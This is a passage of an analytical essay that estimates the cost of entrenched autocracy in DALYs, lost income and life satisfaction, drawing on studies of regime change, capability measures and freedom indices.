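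Some evidence supports adaptation, but not enough to assume it everywhere. Robeyns cites a study which found that earlier disadvantage strongly influenced whether British sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But she also quotes a review of research in developing countries that found only limited support for adaptation. Even when surveys show that aspirations differ between social groups, analysts may not know how to remove the effect of adaptation from the data. In an autocracy, people may also lie to the interviewer.

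Health researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. People who become paraplegic are often miserable at first and then adapt, so their own ratings can understate how much function they have lost. Salomon and colleagues note this drawback of asking patients and survey the general public instead. Putting a higher price on lost freedom wouldn't force Ben to vote, just as a higher disability weight doesn't force treatment on anyone. But healthy people tend to overlook how well they would adapt, so their ratings can overstate the loss, and people in democracies might make the same mistake.

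The charge of paternalism is weaker than usual for entrenchment, because preventing it leaves people free to remove a strongman or re-elect him, while an entrenched regime takes away the choice to remove him. The charge has more force when money is limited, because a funder who corrects Ben's answers might take money away from malaria nets, which poor families do want, to protect a freedom that Ben says he doesn't miss. It would be fairer to show the estimate both with people's answers as given and with the correction, so that readers can see how much the correction changes it.

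### Power that rulers never use

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Ben is unfree however well his rulers treat him. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer for it. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. The slave does as he likes only because his master allows it, and Ben depends on his rulers in the same way.

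Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a more traditional view, reply that what matters is how likely people are to suffer interference. Rulers with unchecked power usually use it, which is why dictatorship makes people less free. If Ben's rulers were certain never to interfere, then on their view he would have lost very little.

Pettit answers that this would let Ben free himself by flattery. If Ben charmed his rulers into leaving him alone, interference would become less likely and he would count as freer, although he would depend on their goodwill as much as before. Pettit argues similarly about adaptive preferences. If freedom only meant being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in his cell.

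This is a strong argument that Ben lacks a kind of freedom, but it doesn't yet show that the lack makes his life worse. Pettit offers three reasons to think it does: dominated people live with more uncertainty, they have to keep guessing what the powerful want, and they have a lower standing than people who can look others in the eye. Satisfaction surveys could pick up the worry and constant caution. But if Ben really feels as content as Ada, his lower standing is the only remaining reason to think his life is worse, and a hedonist would give it no weight.

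Critics add that no society is free of domination, because a large enough group of citizens could always combine against the rest. The sensible response is to treat domination as a matter of degree, since citizens of a democracy would have to organise a huge conspiracy to do what Ben's rulers could do with one order.

An analyst can measure the risk of abuse in ordinary DALYs. If secure rulers had a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) of killing at the Khmer Rouge's rate of 2.5 DALYs per person-year, living under them would mean an expected loss of 0.025 DALYs a year, or about 1 DALY over the reference person's 40 years, even if the killing never happened. An estimate based only on Ben's current health would omit this loss. Any further loss Pettit would count is one that would remain if the risk were zero.

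### Freedom as a means and freedom in itself

Political freedom is valuable as a means when voters remove a government that is ruining them, or when a court releases an innocent prisoner. DALYs can measure the deaths and illnesses that freedom prevents, income equivalents can measure the poverty it prevents, and WELLBYs can measure the fear it prevents, if people report their fear honestly. Any remaining difference between Ada and Ben is the value of freedom in itself.

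It makes sense to put the two on separate lines of the calculation. On the second line, the analyst can multiply the chance that agency matters in itself by its value if it does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and that in that case a year without agency is as bad as losing a tenth of a year of healthy life. The second line would then count each year without agency as a loss of 0.05 years of healthy life.

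0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 DALYs

Both inputs are invented, and someone else could easily choose a value ten times as high. If loss of agency has its own line, a hedonist can set it to zero without changing the rest of the calculation.

Stated preferences don't cleanly separate the loss of agency from other harms. When Ada says she would give up a tenth of her income to keep her vote, she may be thinking of prison and poverty as well as her wish to have a say. An analyst who adds her figure to a separate estimate of deaths and lost income would then count some of the harm twice. A survey could avoid this by telling people that health, income and safety would be the same in both societies, as in the two-person test. But some respondents won't believe this, and their answers will still include the other harms they expect from tyranny. Experiments in which people pay to keep control of a decision avoid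 some of this problem, but they involve much smaller decisions.

### The ICECAP-A questionnaire

Sen's alternative to happiness is to look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Health economists have turned this idea into a short questionnaire, the ICECAP-A, which covers five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* reports that the questionnaire's developers chose these five after interviewing 36 people about what mattered in their lives, then interviewed 18 more to settle the wording.

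*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) set the scores using a survey of a random sample of British adults, 413 of whom gave complete answers. Each respondent saw invented lives combining different levels of the five capabilities, such as complete independence with very little friendship, and picked the best and worst thing about each life. The researchers inferred how much people valued each level from how often they picked it as best or worst, then scaled the results so that full capability scores 1 and no capability scores 0. The autonomy question asks how far people are able to be independent.

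| Able to be independent | Value | Years of full capability lost over 40 years, compared with the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 0.188 | 0 |
| In many things | 0.156 | 1.3 |
| In a few things | 0.084 | 4.2 |
| Not at all | 0.006 | 7.3 |

Autonomy makes up about 18% of the scale, slightly less than stability or attachment. Falling from the second-lowest level of autonomy to the lowest reduces the score by more than twice as much as falling one level from the top.

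The 7.3 years are measured on a scale where zero means having no capability, so an analyst can't enter them as the DALY loss from living under a dictator. Flynn and colleagues point out that death implies no capability, but a living person can have no capability without being as badly off as if they were dead.

The more serious problem is how people interpret the autonomy question. According to *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?*, it reflects a wish to be one's own person and "not a liability to others". A healthy man with a job, like Ben, would probably tick "completely", while someone who needs help getting dressed might tick a lower box even in a very free country.

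The Chinese version makes a political reading even less likely. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a national survey in China, used a translation with an introduction explaining that capability concerns health, work, family finances and social relationships. The researchers scored the answers with the British values because no Chinese ones existed. The introduction and the British values make the questionnaire close to useless for finding out what people lose by living in China's political system, though they may be reasonable for studying parents of sick children.

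*The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* distinguishes the capabilities people value from the factors that determine them, such as income and health. Defenders of the ICECAP-A could say that political freedom is another such factor and so doesn't belong in the measure. If so, losing it should show up as lower scores for stability or achievement. Those scores would capture its value as a means, but not any value it has in itself. Interviewees in Britain didn't make voting one of the five categories, but this is weak evidence that people don't care about it, since they may have taken it for granted.

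The pandemic roughly tested whether people's answers change when a government suddenly restricts what they can do. In *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing*, researchers asked adults in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands to complete the ICECAP-A three times, describing their lives at the time of the survey, during the April 2020 restrictions, and before those restrictions. Lockdown is a poor stand-in for dictatorship because it also deprived people of their friends' company and many pleasures, and the governments that imposed it still faced elections.

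A better approach would be to add a sixth capability, such as being able to help remove the government, and rerun the scoring survey in several kinds of country. If the survey also varied how long each invented person lived, researchers could link the results to death, and so to DALYs. Respondents under an autocracy might still have adapted to having little political power, or be afraid to answer.

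### Counting options

Economists have also tried to rank freedom of choice without asking how people feel. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), start from three conditions that sound reasonable:

1. Having only one option gives no freedom of choice, so all sets with one option rank equally.
2. Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
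3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set ranks higher.

They prove that the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is the one that counts the options in each set. The first condition makes all single-option sets rank equally. The third keeps equally ranked sets equal when further options are added to both, so all sets of the same size rank equally. The second then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

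Taken literally, this means that an election with twenty candidates from the ruling party offers more freedom than one with a single candidate from each of two rival parties. Pattanaik and Xu recognised that this was hard to accept, and presented it partly as a reason to question the conditions. Sen objected that nobody can judge how much freedom a set of options gives without considering how good the options are. But if the analyst uses Ben's own preferences to judge how good they are, the problem of adaptation returns. In a 1998 paper, Pattanaik and Xu suggested counting only the options that a reasonable person might choose. This would exclude the twenty ruling-party candidates if no reasonable person would vote for them, but someone still has to decide who counts as reasonable.

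Even a good count would probably miss most of the difference between Ada and Ben. Ada's vote almost never decides an election. Voters hold the power to remove a government together, so a list of what she can do alone barely includes that power. A ranking also only puts sets of options in order, so it can't be used to work out how many years of healthy life the difference is worth.

### Freedom-adjusted life years

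*Freedom-Adjusted Life Years*, a 2025 web essay, proposes a unit for freedom modelled on the DALY. It starts from the Human Freedom Index, published by two free-market think tanks, the Cato Institute and the Fraser Institute, which combines 86 indicators into a score from 0 to 10 for each country. The loss for each person in a year is

freedom-years lost = (10 − freedom score) ÷ 10

For people the index doesn't cover, the author supplies an estimate.

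| Population | Score | Freedom-years lost per person-year | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9.14 | 0.09 | Index |
| Denmark | 9.04 | 0.10 | Index |
| Bangladesh | 5.52 | 0.45 | Index |
| Syria | 3.10 | 0.69 | Index |
| North Korea | 2.0 | 0.80 | Author's estimate |
| Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh's camps | 1.5 | 0.85 | Author's estimate |
| People in modern slavery | 1.0 | 0.90 | Author's estimate |

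The formula is a bigger problem than the estimated scores. Halving North Korea's score, from 2 to 1, raises the loss only from 0.80 to 0.90. But the formula implies that an enslaved person loses only twice as much freedom as an ordinary Bangladeshi. Bangladesh has about 170 million people, so its total loss would be around 76 million freedom-years a year, well above the 45 million the essay attributes to all the slavery in the world. This implausible result arises partly because the formula counts each point on the index equally, whereas the British respondents in the ICECAP-A survey cared more about losses near the bottom of the scale.

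The essay also compares freedom-years directly with DALYs. It estimates that the world spends about $45 on diabetes research for each DALY the disease causes and less than $1 on lasting solutions for each freedom-year lost in North Korea, and it asks whether North Koreans' suffering is really 45 times less important. The question only makes sense if losing a freedom-year is as bad as losing a year of healthy life. Then a year in North Korea would be worse than a year of acute schizophrenia, which had the highest weight (0.76) in Salomon and colleagues' survey. Forty years in Switzerland, which tops the index, would add up to about 3.4 DALYs. The author did introduce *Freedom-Adjusted Life Years* on a forum as "back-of-the-envelope accounting".

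The unit can also fail the two-person test. The Human Freedom Index covers civil and economic liberties but doesn't score whether people can vote their rulers out. Hong Kong ranked first in its early editions, although most residents had no vote for the head of their government. If Ben's rulers respect his speech, movement and property as much as Ada's government respects hers, the two get the same score. This is a serious flaw when pricing a society whose people are rich but have no say in government, because their main loss is political.

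An index that includes elections would fix that, but the choice of index greatly affects the answer. On the Human Freedom Index, a Dane whose freedom fell to the Syrian level would lose 0.59 freedom-years a year. On Freedom House's scale, which does cover political rights, someone who went from the European Union's average of 90 out of 100 to China's 9 would lose 0.81. The second loss is larger even though China is at peace. The Syrian score also partly reflects physical danger, which an analyst would already have counted as deaths and injuries.

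To use either index, an analyst also needs to know how many DALYs a lost freedom-year is worth. For the Dane, 40 years at the Syrian level would count as 24 DALYs if a lost freedom-year is worth 1 DALY, but 2.4 if it's worth 0.1. No freedom index can supply that value, because its makers never asked anyone to weigh freedom against health.

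## Estimate the deaths, illness and lost income

The extra deaths, illness and poverty that come with autocracy are the easiest losses to price, because researchers have decades of figures on deaths and income for most countries and more than a hundred changes of regime to study. It is harder to tell how much of the difference between democracies and autocracies comes from their politics. All the evidence also concerns autocrats who still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

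### Raw gaps and estimated effects

*Effect of democratic reforms on child mortality* (Pieters, Curzi and colleagues, 2016) found that child mortality was 35% higher in autocracies than in democracies across 62 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Part of this gap probably arises because child deaths fell steeply while many of the countries were becoming democratic, so the average for autocracies includes more of the early years, when more children died everywhere. The gap was about 10% in the 1970s and had disappeared by the 2000s, when both groups had about 65 deaths per 1,000 births.

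To estimate the effect of democracy itself, they used the synthetic control method. They compared each country that became democratic with an artificial twin, a weighted average of countries that stayed autocratic. They chose the weights so that the twin closely matched the real country before the change in child mortality, income, education and other characteristics. Any gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect. In the 24 countries with a good match, child mortality after ten years was on average 5% lower than the twin's, a seventh of the raw gap. The reduction was 9% where child mortality had been above average and 2% elsewhere.

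Even 5% may be too high. Ramos, Flores and Ross (2020), in *Where has democracy helped the poor?*, compared 61 new democracies with their own earlier trends and found an average effect close to zero. Child deaths fell faster than expected in 21 countries, more slowly in 8, and about as expected in 32. But some of their results are hard to believe, such as their estimate that democracy raised child deaths in Chile by almost 50%. Pieters and colleagues find no effect there. Chile's child mortality was already low when democracy returned, so any government would have struggled to keep cutting it at the earlier pace. Still, both teams find that the effect varies greatly between countries and is often too small to detect. *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* suggests that the effect depends partly on the kind of movement that brings democracy about, because this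 affects how well the new institutions work.

Some published figures are much larger. A V-Dem policy brief (2021) reports that infant mortality is 94% lower in full democracies than in closed dictatorships, citing a study that adjusted for some other differences between countries. That figure compares opposite ends of the scale, so it would be a mistake to use it as the effect of a country changing its regime.

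If only people alive today count, child mortality hardly affects the price of entrenchment, because within five years every child under five will have been born after today. Their parents' grief would count, but none of these studies measures it. The remaining life expectancy of people already past early childhood matters most.

### Adult deaths

*The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and stayed democratic with synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of similar countries, drawn here from 55 that remained autocratic throughout. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies than in their synthetic controls.

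The causes of death help explain why adults benefit more clearly from democracy than children do. Foreign donors pay for vaccines and for HIV and malaria treatment under all kinds of regime, and Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added at least ten years to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016 with a lot of donor help. Donors do much less about heart disease and road deaths, so people depend on their own governments for those. Bollyky and colleagues measured each country's accumulated experience of democracy since 1900 and found that it accounted for 22% of the variation over time in deaths from cardiovascular disease, about twice as much as GDP did. It accounted for only 4% of the variation for malaria and neglected tropical diseases.

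Elections seem to be the part of democracy that matters most for health. When Bollyky and colleagues took free and fair elections out of their measure of democracy, the measure's link with deaths from heart disease, road injuries and tuberculosis was no longer statistically significant. Taking out freedom of expression or association made no such difference. This fits the theory that politicians look after people's health because voters can remove them, but the study can't rule out other explanations.

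Entrenchment would take democracy away, so studies of countries that became less democratic are more relevant. Wigley, Dieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Autocratisation and universal health coverage*, studied 17 low- and middle-income countries that began to autocratise between 2000 and 2010. They counted a country as autocratising if its score fell by at least 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral democracy index. They built the comparison from 119 countries that never autocratised.

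| Ten years after autocratisation began | Actual | Estimated without autocratisation |
|---|---|---|
| Further years a five-year-old could expect to live | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| Effective health coverage, out of 100 | 47.6 | 51.1 |

Life expectancy and health coverage still improved in these countries, but more slowly than they would have otherwise. Patients also paid more out of pocket. Wigley and colleagues put the difference at 5.1%, but they calculated it on the logarithm of spending, so in dollars it is probably more than 20%. At least 13 of the 17 countries did worse than expected on each measure. The main exceptions were Nepal, Liberia and Bangladesh, which soon became more democratic than they had been before, a recovery that an entrenched regime would rule out.

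There are good reasons to think these figures understate the harm. A fall of 0.1 on the index is small compared with going from full democracy to dictatorship, and six of the countries were already autocracies when the decline began. The life expectancy figures also leave out wars, epidemics and natural disasters, when bad government can be especially deadly. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, more democratic countries tended to have fewer excess deaths, according to *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*. However, none of the 17 countries was rich, and a wealthy country's hospitals might deteriorate less under a dictator.

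### From life expectancy to DALYs

A life expectancy figure describes someone who spends a whole life facing the death rates of a single year. Dividing the years lost by the years lived therefore gives a loss per person-year. For the countries that autocratised, this is

0.8 ÷ 66.9 = 0.012 DALYs per person-year

or about half a DALY over the reference person's 40 years. But most people die old, so someone with 40 years left still has most of the extra risk ahead. If the reference person lost the full 0.8 years, the figure would be 0.02 DALYs per person-year. Reversing the 3% gain that Bollyky and colleagues found would make it 0.03.

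These figures count only deaths. Worse health care also leaves people living with untreated illness, which none of the studies measures in DALYs. A reasonable working figure for deaths and illness together is 0.02 DALYs per person-year, with a range from zero to 0.04.

### Income after democracy begins and after it ends

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because countries tend to democratise just after their economies have shrunk. The researchers dealt with this in three ways:

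- They adjusted for each country's recent GDP and for its permanent characteristics.
- They compared new democracies with autocracies that had similar recent GDP, without assuming how the effect would develop over time.
- They used regional waves of democratisation, which make a country more likely to become democratic for reasons that have little to do with its own economy.

All three methods gave similar estimates. About 25 years after becoming democratic, a country's GDP per head is 20% to 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. The political scientist Maya Tudor reviewed fifteen global studies from the past decade and reports that thirteen found clear positive effects and none found a negative one.

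*Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) compares income in countries where democracy broke down between 1999 and 2023 with income in countries that stayed democratic, allowing for world economic trends that affect some countries more than others. On average, breakdown lowered income per head by about 1.5%, and the loss reached 4% to 6% after two decades.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on gains. Many of the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the size of the loss depends on the definition of democracy. By one common definition, the loss becomes clear only after about 16 years. Roughly a quarter of the 39 countries that lost democracy by this definition spent more than 18 years in autocracy, so the figure of 4% to 6% depends on about ten countries. The most consistent result is that losing free and fair elections costs 1% to 2.5%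 of income. Weaker courts and less freedom of expression had no clear effect on income, so GDP losses can't be used to price censorship.

The estimated income loss from democratic breakdown is smaller than the loss that would undo the gain from democratisation, even when the researchers use the same method for both. Undoing a 20% gain would take a fall of about 17%. *How does democracy cause growth?*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2023), put the average gain at 3% to 4%, rising to about 10% after 20 to 30 years.

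Part of the difference comes from the data. The countries that lost democracy had spent only 11 or 12 years in autocracy on average, while the new democracies had been democratic for 23. Many breakdowns also came after the 2008 financial crisis, when slow growth in the comparison democracies would hide some of the loss.

The difference could also be real. New democracies come to resemble one another, with contested elections and limits on rulers, whereas countries that lose democracy can end up with very different regimes. They also still have their schools, roads and skilled workers when elections stop. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt find tentative signs that governments spend less on education after free elections end, which would take decades to fully affect incomes. Forty years of entrenchment could therefore reduce incomes by more than anyone has yet measured.

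Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, give a reason to expect a smaller loss. They find that GDP per head is about 20% lower in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, than in either democracies or full autocracies. One explanation is that rival elites in a hybrid regime each take what they can while they have the chance, whereas a secure autocrat gains from a larger economy. If this is right, a country that becomes partly autocratic gets poorer, but a country under a completely secure dictator might not. An entrenched regime would probably be closer to a secure dictatorship, so the range for lost income should include zero.

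### Converting lost income

A 5% loss of income changes log income by ln(0.95) = −0.051. Dividing the size of that change by ln(2) = 0.693 gives 0.074 of a halving for each person-year. At Coefficient Giving's rate of three doublings per DALY, that is about 0.025 DALYs. The table gives the results for other losses.

| Fall in income | Change in log income | Halvings per person-year | DALYs per person-year |
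|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (average after breakdown) | −0.015 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 5% (after two decades) | −0.051 | 0.074 | 0.025 |
| 17% (a 20% gain reversed) | −0.182 | 0.263 | 0.088 |

The 5% income loss takes about twenty years to arrive, so it does not apply to all 40 of the reference person's years. If income is 1.5% lower for the first twenty years and 5% lower for the next twenty, the average loss is 0.048 halvings, or 0.016 DALYs per person-year. Adding the 0.02 for health gives about 0.036 DALYs per person-year, or 1.4 DALYs over 40 years. A one-point drop in life satisfaction would be about seven times as bad.

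GDP per head can also hide losses among poorer people. *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) found that US states that became less democratic between 2000 and 2023 didn't systematically have lower average incomes, but did have more inequality and poverty. With diminishing returns to income, greater inequality lowers welfare even if the average stays the same. If someone with twice another person's income takes a tenth of that person's income, the poorer person loses 0.15 doublings of income and the richer one gains only 0.07.

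### The autocratic gamble

Average effects don't show how much economic growth varies among autocracies. Tudor reports that in every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. Economists call this the autocratic gamble. China and Singapore grew quickly under autocracy, but many other autocracies stagnated or collapsed.

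Kind rulers probably don't explain why some autocracies grew fast, which weakens the hope that a well-meaning group could take power and repeat their success. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) scored more than 100 countries on "long-term benevolence", using six indicators that include equal access to education and health care, and whether governments spend on public goods or on favours for particular groups. Very few autocracies stand out on this score, and democracies score higher across the whole range. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably owed their growth to rulers' self-interest, for example because growth made a regime more popular and more secure.

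When income has diminishing returns, a wider spread can be harmful even if the average doesn't change. Suppose a regime is equally likely to leave everyone's income 50% higher or 50% lower than it would have been. Average income is the same as before, but the expected change in welfare is

½ × 0.585 − ½ × 1 = −0.21 doublings

because a 50% rise is worth 0.585 of a doubling and a 50% fall is a whole halving. This is as bad as a certain 13% fall in income.

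Adding a penalty like this to the 5% loss would be wrong, though. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, estimate effects on the logarithm of income, so their averages already give a halving as much weight as a doubling. If a regime is equally likely to multiply incomes by 1.5 or divide them by 1.5, the expected change in log income is zero. An extra penalty makes sense only if you think the value of extra money falls faster as income rises than a logarithm implies. At the Treasury's rate of 1.3, this gamble is as bad as a certain 2.4% fall in income.

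The published averages may still understate the danger. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt give less weight to countries with extreme results, which makes sense for estimating a typical effect. But an expected loss should count economic collapses at full weight, even if they're rare. Entrenchment would also make bad outcomes last, because people couldn't remove a ruler who ruined the economy.

### Rulers who don't need workers

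If fast-growing autocracies succeeded because their rulers gained from a healthy and productive population, the results may not carry over to rulers with advanced AI, who would gain less from one. The studies cover rulers who no longer have to win elections but still need workers. If AI did nearly all the work, such rulers would no longer need workers either, and no country has ever been in that position.

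GDP per head would then be a poor guide to how people live. Suppose AI triples output and the regime keeps the entire gain, leaving everyone else's income at today's level. GDP per head would be the same as in a democracy that shared the gain equally, where incomes would have tripled. Compared with that democracy, people outside the regime lose 1.58 halvings of income, or about 0.53 DALYs per person-year, which is over thirty times the income loss estimated from past breakdowns.

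The loss could also vanish if AI made medical care so cheap that even an indifferent ruler would provide it to avoid unrest, or if it made the regime's civil service more competent. *Socioeconomic, institutional, environmental, and demographic determinants of population health* finds that in 90 developing countries, a one-unit rise in a score for government effectiveness is associated with about 2.4 more years of life expectancy. But a democracy could use the same technology, so the regime would have to use it *better* for the loss to become a gain. It might do so by enforcing tobacco or road-safety rules that voters would reject, or by ending the struggles between rival elites that seem to hold hybrid regimes back. Either is possible, but the record of past autocrats gives little reason to expect it.

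In an existing autocracy, people lose only what democracy would have brought them in their expected years of freedom (8 out of 40 in the earlier example). The benefits of democracy build up slowly, so 8 years would bring only a small part of the 20% gain in income, though most of the 3% gain in life expectancy. If both gains grow steadily, each loss is about 0.003 DALYs per person-year.

The table gives rough losses, in DALYs per person-year, for the four cases. The right-hand column relies on invented assumptions about what the rulers would do.

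| Case | If rulers act like past autocrats | If rulers no longer need workers |
|---|---|---|
| Violent tyranny | 2.5 while killing continues at the Khmer Rouge's rate, plus lost income | At least as bad, since killing people no longer costs the rulers workers |
| Surveillance autocracy | About 0.04 | 0.53 for income alone if output triples and rulers keep the gain |
| Rich society without a say | Between zero and 0.04 | Zero if handouts match incomes in a democracy, 0.33 if they are half as large, and below zero if the regime provides more |
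| Existing autocracy made permanent | About 0.006 | About 0.05 more if rulers cut incomes by a tenth |

The left-hand figures rest on much better evidence, but they may not matter most. A 10% chance of a surveillance autocracy whose rulers keep all the gains from AI would add 0.053 DALYs per person-year to the expected loss, more than the whole estimate from past autocracies.

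## Estimate the loss in life satisfaction

The early deaths, illness and lost income that followed past breakdowns of democracy come to about 0.036 DALYs per person-year. For the reference person, that is as bad as a drop of 0.14 points in life satisfaction. People might also be unhappy because they fear the police or resent having no say, and satisfaction surveys could pick up such feelings. But Flavin's *Democracy and Life Satisfaction* cites a review of 37 studies of political institutions and happiness that found conflicting results for democracy.

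Most of the researchers below use one of two surveys. The Gallup World Poll asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 1 to 10. That scale has nine intervals instead of ten, so an analyst has to increase differences on it by a ninth to get WELLBYs.

### Countries that changed regime

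Prati (2024), in *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being*, combined Gallup data from 166 countries for 2005 to 2021 with V-Dem's list of regime changes, which included 22 turns to autocracy and 18 to democracy. He measured how satisfaction in these countries changed from the year before the regime change, compared with countries that kept the same regime, holding GDP per head constant. He found no clear and consistent effect in either direction on life satisfaction or on how often people felt happy, worried, angry or sad.

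His estimates average a loss of 0.03 points over the year of a turn to autocracy and the five years after it. Satisfaction was also fairly flat in the years beforehand, so the harm doesn't seem to have arrived early. After a turn to democracy, the estimates average a gain of 0.12 points. But satisfaction in those countries had already risen by 0.33 points between three years and one year before the change, so the later gain could be the same trend continuing.

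With only 22 events, the estimates are imprecise. Five years after a turn to autocracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.51 points to a gain of 0.45. A study this small could easily miss a loss of half a point, which would be 0.125 DALYs per person-year, more than three times the estimate for health and income. The estimates for later years depend on even fewer countries, because a country that lost its democracy in 2018, for example, had only three more years of data.

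Flavin used Gallup data for about 150 countries from 2005 to 2020. He compared each country with itself over time and removed year-to-year changes shared by all countries. None of his three measures of democracy had a statistically significant link with satisfaction. On V-Dem's electoral democracy index, his best estimate is that moving from the bottom of the scale to the top adds 0.21 points, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

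His simplest measure, which is only whether a country is a democracy, gives a more precise estimate. Being a democracy changes satisfaction by between −0.2 and 0.2 points. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence about the effect after decades, since a country that changed regime during the study had at most fifteen years of data afterwards.

Flavin also tested six World Bank measures of how well countries are governed. Only government effectiveness, which covers the quality of public services and the civil service, was clearly linked to life satisfaction. A one-standard-deviation increase in effectiveness was associated with a third of a point more satisfaction. On this evidence, a dictator who ran hospitals and schools well might avoid much of the loss.

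### What controlling for income removes

Prati and Flavin hold GDP per head constant. If democracy makes people more satisfied by making them richer, the studies' results leave out that benefit. Controlling for income makes sense when the analyst will add a separate estimate of lost income, but not when the analyst treats the controlled result as the whole loss.

Past breakdowns of democracy suggest an average income loss of 0.048 halvings over forty years. At the Treasury's high rate of 1.36 points per doubling, that would lower life satisfaction by 0.07 points. If entrenchment instead reversed the whole 20% income gain that Acemoglu and colleagues found, the eventual loss would be 0.36 points at the same rate.

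Other controls can also remove too much of the effect. In one version of his model, Flavin controls for people's satisfaction with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. Lowering that satisfaction might be one of the main ways a dictatorship makes people unhappy. The control made little difference, though. His estimate for the electoral democracy index was 0.25 points with it and 0.21 in the version without it.

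### People who have lived longer under democracy

Loriente (2025), in *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, looked at much longer periods. He used surveys of about 418,000 people in 103 countries between 1981 and 2022 and counted how many years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. People of different ages in the same country often have very different totals. He assumed that satisfaction within each age group would have followed parallel trends across countries if people's experience of democracy had been the same.

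He found that an extra 18 years of democracy raises life satisfaction by 0.148 standard deviations, or about 0.35 points on the 1 to 10 scale. Converted to WELLBYs, each year of democracy adds about 0.021 points. Suppose that losing a year of democracy does as much harm as gaining one does good. The reference person would fall a little further behind every year and end up 0.84 points lower after four decades. The average loss over the whole period would be half that:

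0.021 × 40 ÷ 2 = 0.42 WELLBYs per person-year

This result is consistent with Prati's. Five years after a turn to autocracy, Loriente's estimate implies a loss of only about 0.1 points, well inside Prati's margin of error. Both could be right if the harm builds up slowly.

Loriente doesn't control for income and finds that democracy also improves people's reported income and health, so some of the 0.42 must overlap with the losses already estimated. If democracy's 20% income gain were reversed evenly over 25 years, and satisfaction responded at the Treasury's rate, lost income would account for about 0.25 of the 0.42, or less if satisfaction responded more weakly.

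People who grew up in democracies may also simply be more optimistic, or more inclined to give high answers. Loriente replies that such a bias would have to be implausibly uniform to produce the same pattern for income, health, satisfaction and happiness. This isn't very reassuring, since all four are self-reported and a cheerful person might well rate them all higher. He also finds that democracy raised people's sense of control over their own lives by only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, which is more helpful because a general habit of giving high answers should have raised that more.

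He also checked democracy scores from the ten years before each person was born, which shouldn't affect life satisfaction, and found no sign that they did. He got similar results when he used only the part of each country's democracy that followed from political changes in neighbouring countries. But the study has a single author, and most of its evidence concerns people who gained democracy. Losing democracy seems to lower income by less than gaining it raises income.

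### Differences between countries

Bromo, Pacek and Radcliff (2024), in *Varieties of democracy and life satisfaction*, compared 103 countries in the early 2010s. They controlled for income, unemployment, welfare spending, the share of old people and the quality of government. A move from 0 to 1 on V-Dem's democracy measures was associated with life satisfaction 0.4 to 1 point higher, depending on the kind of democracy. The difference was largest for participatory democracy, which includes referendums, local government and active civic groups. Two of the five estimates, including the smallest, weren't statistically significant.

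Scores for liberal democracy in the sample ran from 0.04 to 0.87, and no real country moves the full distance from 0 to 1. A fall across the sample's whole range would lower life satisfaction by 0.44 points. For participatory democracy, the largest possible fall would lower it by about 0.74. These estimates come from comparing different countries at one time, so culture or history may explain some of the gap. Satisfied people might also find it easier to keep a democracy going. But the controls for welfare spending and quality of government could hide some of the harm, because a dictator might make both worse.

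*The Association between Subjective Well-being and Regime Type across 78 countries* (Prati, 2022) grouped about 132,000 people by which of V-Dem's four regime types they lived under. It adjusted for personal income, their country's income level and region, and other differences.

| Type of regime | Average satisfaction, 1 to 10 | Gap from liberal democracy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 7.11 | −0.01 |
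| Electoral autocracy | 6.82 | −0.53 |
| Electoral democracy | 7.23 | −0.24 |
| Liberal democracy | 7.51 | – |

People in electoral autocracies, which hold unfair elections, were the least satisfied, while people in closed autocracies were about as satisfied as people in liberal democracies. Prati suggests that electoral autocracies may suffer from instability and conflict, which would fit Campos and colleagues' finding that hybrid regimes are poorer than either democracies or full autocracies. If so, people under an entrenched regime might lose less satisfaction than people in electoral autocracies, because an entrenched regime would presumably be stable.

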